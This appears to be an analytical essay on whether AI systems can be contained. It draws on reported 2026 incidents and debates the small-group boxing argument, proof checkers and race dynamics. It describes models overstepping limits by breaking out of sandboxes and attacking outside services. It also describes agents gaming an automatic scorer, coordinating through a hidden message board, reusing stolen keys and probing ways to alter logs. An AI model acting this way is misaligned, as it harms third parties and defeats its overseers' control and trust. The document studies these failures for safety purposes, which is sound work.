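Anthropic's first explanation was that its cases were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this reading, someone had left internet access open, so the cases provide little evidence about how well a sealed enclosure would hold. The models didn't need any technique to get online, and they used basic techniques to attack their targets.

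Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation in September. The explanation had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they kept describing the real internet as part of a simulation. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. Those two faults explain why the models did harm once they were online, but Anthropic still believes that none of the four cases would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned, and that seems right.

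The Hugging Face case is harder to dismiss as a setup error. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, and the agents got through by combining flaws that nobody knew about. A more careful builder could still have avoided this route by copying the necessary software into the sandbox in advance, or by using a small verified program to control the connection. OpenAI has since removed the package service from that research environment, so the service evidently wasn't essential.

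The opposite reading is that people will keep leaving openings like these because they are useful. OpenAI provided the package service so that agents could install software, and the UK institute allowed internet access as a standard part of its hacking tests. Anthropic admits it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. OpenAI warns that accidental gaps often come from human error, or from several unrelated changes made over days or weeks. These are well-funded organisations with many security experts, and models well below superintelligence found the gaps.

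Fixing the gaps didn't always work either. In early July, OpenAI took the damaged package service offline, blocked the known flaws and removed the login details that agents had shared. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and on 13 July agents stole the service's signing key. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain control of the service. A single reset wasn't enough, because the signing key was stolen after the repairs. OpenAI would have had to clear away whatever each run left behind before starting the next.

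Erasing a sandbox also doesn't help if the model has already learned from it. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but during training they began leaving notes for one another in the package service, which made it a storage channel in Lampson's sense. The repairs in July wiped out this message board, but agents whose model had trained while it existed soon built another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together the agents achieved things they probably couldn't have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest.

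*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Yampolskiy as expecting more such incidents because AI models are "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable". He was right to expect more, but the evidence that models are uncontrollable is weaker. OpenAI located the models responsible, shut them down and locked away their weights, the stored numbers that make up a model. It could do this because the agents had never copied themselves out of its reach.

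The two readings mostly concern different questions. The setup errors don't show whether a carefully built wall would hold, but they are good evidence about whether people will build one and maintain it. A proof about an enclosure holds only if its assumptions are true, and "there is no internet connection" is among the most basic. That assumption was false in tests at Anthropic's testing partner from January onwards, and neither company noticed until July. Somebody could easily have checked the connection before each test, but an enclosure's keepers would have to remember many such checks for years.

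None of the agents seems to have pursued freedom for its own sake. Many had impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor whom Nolan interviewed, points out that the models never deviated from the goal they had been given. They behaved much like the hypothetical *Super Mario* player that breaks into the software around its game to raise its score.

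Their narrow goal also made the agents easier to catch. They researched how to alter the records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they did so to trick the scorer, not people. A system trying to hide from people would probably have left fewer traces. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, and it now expects staff to pause a run if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. That would have been soon enough in July, but a system that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, as in Vinge's example, would have the equivalent of 57 years to think in those 30 minutes.

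### Unreleased models

Not releasing a model doesn't contain it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and an internal research model carried out one of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. Testing in advance also gave too little warning. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured, and Anthropic says its checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment as severe as in the cases it disclosed.

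Afterwards, OpenAI paused part of its training to strengthen its security, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and wants the industry to adopt a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. A pause gives developers time to repair an enclosure, but OpenAI's agents found another way out about a day after testing restarted in July.

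### The missing count of successes

We can't tell from these cases how often enclosures fail, because companies disclose failures but rarely count the runs that stayed contained. Anthropic's July review comes closest, with containment failing in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but only some of them had the faulty setup. The figure therefore averages enclosures that had an open connection with ones that didn't, and shouldn't be read as the chance of failure per run for either kind.

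The number of failures is uncertain too. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, and the victims it contacted hadn't noticed the break-ins, so similar cases elsewhere could easily have gone unnoticed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, which is reassuring about Anthropic but not about developers who haven't searched their own transcripts. At OpenAI, the three outside investigators spent only six days on site and concentrated on a single week in July.

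Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the UK institute's 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. This rate measures how often the model misbehaved in an enclosure that wasn't sealed, so it can't be used to estimate how often a sealed one would fail.

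There is some evidence of containment working. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find faulty setups that models had made use of, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. This record is hard to interpret because Anthropic's statement did not give the number of runs. With 95% confidence, a thousand independent runs without a failure would put the chance of failure per run below about 0.3%, and a million would put it below about 0.0003%.

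Many runs against the same sandbox may not be independent. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries, so counting them as 700 separate failures would exaggerate the risk. Likewise, a thousand runs without an escape may show only that no agent has yet found a flaw that all of them could use. Hacking tests are also an unusual sample, since they reward persistence and run without the normal safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

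## Could a small group without AGI build the enclosure first?

The enclosures that failed in 2026 surrounded models that companies already had and wanted to use. Someone who believes in containment could answer that this is the wrong order. A small, careful group could finish the enclosure before any superintelligence exists, then run one only inside it. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction:

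1. The builders move first, since they can design and test the enclosure before there is anything dangerous to put in it.
2. They can build a strong enough wall without being as intelligent as the captive.
3. Non-AGI tools can check the wall for flaws.
4. The system runs only inside the enclosure, from the moment it starts.
5. It stays there.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Even if each has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all are true is about 59%.

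### The closest published arguments

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, defend a similar approach, arguing that mathematical proof can restrain a system of any intelligence. They would rely heavily on proof-carrying code. But they want powerful hardware everywhere, not just in one building, to run only programs that come with a proof of safety, and a small group can't impose that on the world's chip makers. They also expect AGI to help people write the safety requirements, and the small group wouldn't have that help.

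*On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts anyone could prove that a real AGI would keep its original goals. He thinks such a proof might work only for an imaginary AGI that needs an impossible amount of computing power. The small group needs proofs only about the wall, so Goertzel's objection matters less to the group.

Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* also relies on tools short of AGI. It proposes a national effort to rewrite existing software in a verifiably secure form, with AI doing much of the work. However, these tools would make the world safer while nobody builds a superintelligence. People could wait until someone can guarantee that building one is safe, and almost everyone would still get the benefits later.

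### Moving first

People can plausibly start first. In one argument from an online forum, the future is a game in which people can make some unknown number of moves before an AGI makes any. For example, they could build limits into computer chips or sign treaties. Moves made after the AGI arrives are less trustworthy, because it may have talked people into bad ones.

The drawback of moving first is that the other side can study the result. A captive trained on public writing may have read the plans, so the builders can't rely on secrecy. They also have to prepare for an opponent they have never met. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its border with Germany, years before the German invasion of 1940, and the main attack went around it. Even though an enclosure has walls on every side, a captive could similarly escape through a channel its builders never thought of.

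The builders don't know how much time they have, either. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) expects many small improvements to gradually blur the line between narrow AI and AGI unless there is effective regulation. A group waiting for a clear sign that time is running out might therefore never see one.

### Guards less clever than the prisoner

Keepers can block an exit without foreseeing every plan a captive superintelligence might make. This weakens the view, examined in the forum essay *option control*, that only a superintelligent agent can stop another from gaining a decisive advantage.

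Prisons work partly in this way. Some prisoners are cleverer than all their guards, and prisoners usually outnumber guards, yet few escape from the most secure prisons. However, prison designers have learned from centuries of escapes, and the builders of the first enclosure for a superintelligence would have no such history. Escapes can also depend on outside accomplices, whom a sealed AI would have to find among its keepers. The drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán escaped from a Mexican maximum-security prison in 2015 through a tunnel about a mile long that his accomplices had dug.

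High-containment laboratories hold dangerous viruses behind sealed doors and air filters. Viruses have no intelligence, but some have still escaped. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near a laboratory site at Pirbright in England, and investigators thought the virus had probably escaped through leaking drains. A superintelligence would search for leaks, so its keepers would have to maintain its enclosure much more carefully.

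No prison or laboratory has ever held anything far cleverer than everyone outside, so limits that apply to any intelligence are better evidence that the builders could succeed. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan's assumed powers increase, up to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, add shielding and finally use a one-time pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that perfect containment may never exist, but they think safeguards like these could still delay a superintelligence and make it easier to catch.

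*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post responding to the RAND report, raises the concern that people may be like medieval knights trying to protect themselves from nuclear weapons by restricting access to horses and swords, though it adds that the threat may not be like this at all. The comparison is a good warning against safeguards that depend on guessing what the attacker will use. It applies less to a one-time pad, which doesn't depend on such guesses.

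Slow procedures may also hold back a superintelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that mandatory approvals delay very intelligent agents disproportionately, because these agents spend so little time on everything else. Suppose a project needs ten approvals, each taking five days. Approvals take up about 5% of the total time if a human team needs 1,000 days for the rest of the work, but 98% if an AI does the rest in one day. The paper concedes that such controls can't stop an agent that bypasses them before anyone responds and acts as soon as it has control.

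### Tools that write proofs and find flaws

AI got much better at writing machine-checked proofs during 2026. In February, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) described a specialised tool that writes proofs for the seL4 kernel. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that two general reasoning models failed on a typical seL4 theorem because they misused one of its specialised proof commands.

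By July, a general coding agent was completing proofs that can take an expert days. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Code the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Whenever the proof checker rejected an attempt, the agent received the exact error and could try again, up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas, or supporting theorems, without help from human experts. Earlier AI systems had proved roughly 12% to 48% of the theorems they attempted, mostly on easier material. In August, Claude took about eleven days to write a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

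These tools could probably check much of an enclosure's software, but they are doubtful examples of "non-AGI tools". Kan and colleagues used an everyday programming product that had no special training in proofs. Keep The Future Human counts an AI as a tool if it doesn't combine high levels of autonomy, generality and capability. An agent that can work through thousands of difficult proofs unaided, and also write most other kinds of software, has quite a lot of all three. It may still fall short of AGI, but it isn't a narrow program like a spelling checker.

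*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposes a way to make very powerful tools that stay narrow, such as a superintelligent theorem prover that knows nothing about language or politics. Developers would first have an AI produce a compact learner with almost no knowledge of the world, then teach that learner a single subject. This wouldn't help the small group much, because the process starts with an AI that can already improve itself rapidly. Drexler also warns that people could combine safe, specialized tools into a risky system.

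It might not matter how general the builders' tools are. A weaker version of the argument still holds if untrusted AI writes the proofs and a small, trusted program checks them. Kan and colleagues still had to block a few shortcuts, such as assuming the theorem or deleting it from the file. This version also requires that the checker work and that the theorem be the right one.

Several flaws in Lean, a widely used proof checker, show that the first condition can fail:

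- In July, Lean (2026) fixed a flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the core of the checker could make it accept any theorem, true or false. The recommended method for checking suspicious proofs was not vulnerable.
- Another flaw did get past the recommended method. Ramana Kumar used it to publish a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. As Lean explained, a separate checker called nanoda did not share the flaw but had one of its own, and a single false proof could exploit both. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.
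- In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean apparently approving a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The flaw was in code for cutting up text, outside the core of the checker, and the security firm found it while using GPT-5.6.

That month's release of Lean also listed three flaws that AI testing had found in the core. The builders can use the same kind of testing before they seal anything in, but they have to stop at some point, and they won't know how many flaws are left. The Collatz case also shows that a second checker helps less if an attacker can look for a flaw in each.

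Both human readers and Claude could see the cheat in Kumar's proof. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* predicts that within a year a false proof will survive both AI and human scrutiny. If that happens, the builders will need better checkers before they can rely on proofs from a possibly hostile AI.

Flaws can also turn up in the software beneath the part that has been proved correct. In April, kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reported that a specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. A verified file compressor led to this discovery. AFL, a tool far short of AGI that tests programs with many altered inputs, found another flaw in a part of the compressor that reads archives.

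Choosing the right theorem may be harder than proving it. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software problems. Given a correct formal specification, the model solved 95%, compared with 85% unaided. When it wrote its own specifications, it did no better than unaided, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones covered only some of the required behaviour. A specification for an enclosure could have the same fault if it barred data from leaving through the network card but didn't mention the cooling fan.

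Ma and colleagues could compare each specification with a known correct repair. The builders would have no known correct answer for "nothing gets out", so they would have to think of every important requirement. AI could suggest some they had missed, but a proof checker can't determine whether the list is complete.

### Danger during training

A plan to finish the enclosure before switching on the AGI doesn't fit how developers make AI. A model gains its abilities gradually during training, which can take weeks or months on thousands of chips. *how do we align an agi without getting socially engineered* points out that researchers probably can't predict exactly when an AGI will emerge, and that it may try to escape at any point in training or testing. Turchin thinks the first real AGI is likely to appear during an experiment or by accident inside a narrower system. OpenAI's agents in 2026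 first reached the internet during training, well before the attack that made them famous.

The enclosure would therefore have to surround the whole training run. In principle, a developer could copy all the data and software into a building, cut the connections and then start training. This would be expensive, partly because nobody would know in advance which runs needed it. If the 200th run were the first to produce a dangerous system, the developer would also have sealed the 199 harmless runs before it.

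The builders might also have no say in where the training happens. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* calls it very unlikely that AGI will come from a basement, or even a top corporate laboratory, and predicts a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Its prediction about corporate laboratories looks doubtful, since companies are building the leading models, but those companies are not small groups. A small group could design an excellent enclosure and still have to persuade the owners of the chips to use it.

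The same post gives a reason for hope, predicting that the first AGI will be like the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, rather than Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. The Chicago Pile produced only about half a watt on its first run in 1942, so physicists could study a chain reaction at low power. If early AGIs are similarly weak, developers may have several years to study them in sandboxes and improve the enclosure. This depends on abilities growing slowly enough for developers to notice, and on developers sandboxing the weak systems from the start.

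### Rivals without an enclosure

An enclosure doesn't protect against a superintelligence that somebody else builds, so Turchin calls boxing a local solution. He adds that preventing a dangerous AI in one place may lead to one somewhere else.

Rivals may not be far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model whose weights anyone can download was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If that pattern continued, a group that sealed the first superintelligence might have less than a year before people with no enclosure could download something similar. Even a perfect enclosure would provide only that much time, unless the group used it to change what everyone else did.

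Rivals also have reasons not to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI on the assumption that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. A developer who believed this would worry that a rival could reach AGI first if it spent a year building a better enclosure. A researcher writing on Anthropic's alignment blog expects that competition, weak regulation and the huge potential benefits will lead people to use early AGI before they know it is safe. The researcher still thinks a good outcome is likely if developers muddle through.

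A different model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), suggests that selfish countries might agree to stop. The result depends on how much the winner gains, how much an uncontrolled superintelligence would cost everyone, and how uncertain the technology is. To see why the cost matters, imagine a simplified case in which one country has paused and the other is deciding whether to race. Racing has an 80% chance of a safe win worth 100 points and a 20% chance of a disaster that costs C points:

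expected gain from racing = 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × C

If C is 100, racing gains 60 points on average, so the country races. If C is 1,000, racing loses 120 points, so the country does better by pausing too. The two choices are equally good when C is 400. This reasoning only leads to a pause if the country believes the risk is real and its rival has paused. If the rival races anyway, the country faces much of the risk whatever it does, and pausing alone looks less attractive.

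### Pressure to connect the captive

An owner who resists rivals may still want to connect the system to something outside the enclosure. Trading firms let programs act within fractions of a second because a person would be too slow to approve each trade. For the same reason, armed forces have considered letting people supervise weapons instead of approving every shot. Consumer products are moving in this direction too. In December 2026, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through users' connected accounts. A company selling answers from a sealed oracle would have to compete with products like these.

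Drexler assumes these pressures will lead people to use superintelligence widely, because it would be unwise to count on them not to. The owners might also change their minds in an emergency. A government losing a war could decide that even a small chance of rescue was worth opening the enclosure.

The keepers could make such decisions harder to carry out. A commenter on *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* suggests leaving release off the list of official outcomes for each phase of a project. A stricter option, from the forum argument about making moves early, is to remove people's ability to make new moves once AGI exists. That would protect them from bad advice but also stop them from correcting a mistake in the original plan.

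Strong security also doesn't guarantee that people will use it carefully. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000".

### Warnings, rules and nuclear reactors

A frightening but survivable accident might make people more careful. The failures of 2026 did lead OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training. But companies under commercial pressure may go back to their old habits, and there may be no warning if the first system able to escape can also do irreversible harm.

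Regulation could bind rivals who ignore the warnings. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to the approval of new drugs, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically. It is hard to know how well such rules would work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 American experts because the effectiveness of the available measures was still uncertain. Relying on regulation also changes the original argument, because a small group that invented an enclosure would still need governments to require everyone to use it.

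Nuclear power is an encouraging example of people controlling something dangerous for decades. Turchin bases his own plan on it, with four levels of defence:

- The design itself makes a runaway reaction unlikely.
- Detectors notice a dangerous rise in neutrons, and emergency rods drop into the reactor to stop it.
- Physical barriers hold back whatever gets past the controls.
- Measures outside the plant limit the damage if the barriers fail.

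Reactor designers rely mainly on preventing a runaway reaction, because the outer structure would be a much weaker defence against one. Another commenter on *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* similarly argues that a reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb mainly because it lacks some of the necessary parts. The equivalent for AI would be a system that can't improve itself without limit. Turchin accordingly thinks his measures could help prevent a superintelligence but not contain one. The comparison therefore supports careful engineering of weaker systems more than the small group's plan to enclose a superintelligence.

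An AI's intentions are also harder to monitor than neutrons. Turchin would like to catch an AI after it decides to turn against its keepers but before it learns to hide the decision. That period might last only a millisecond, and he notes that the inner workings of most neural networks are hard to read.

Reactor engineers have also been able to learn from accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* raises the worry that AI developers might not get a second try. This is a strong objection to any plan that needs its first real test to succeed, because software rarely works on the first attempt.

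The builders can reduce the danger by testing each part separately, having people and weaker AIs attack the whole enclosure, and repairing it after every failure. One commenter on *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* prefers such experiments, with plenty of redundancy, to gambling the future on "a brittle mathematical proof". Using both would be better, since tests can reveal a false assumption in a proof, and a proof can cover attacks that no tester would think of.
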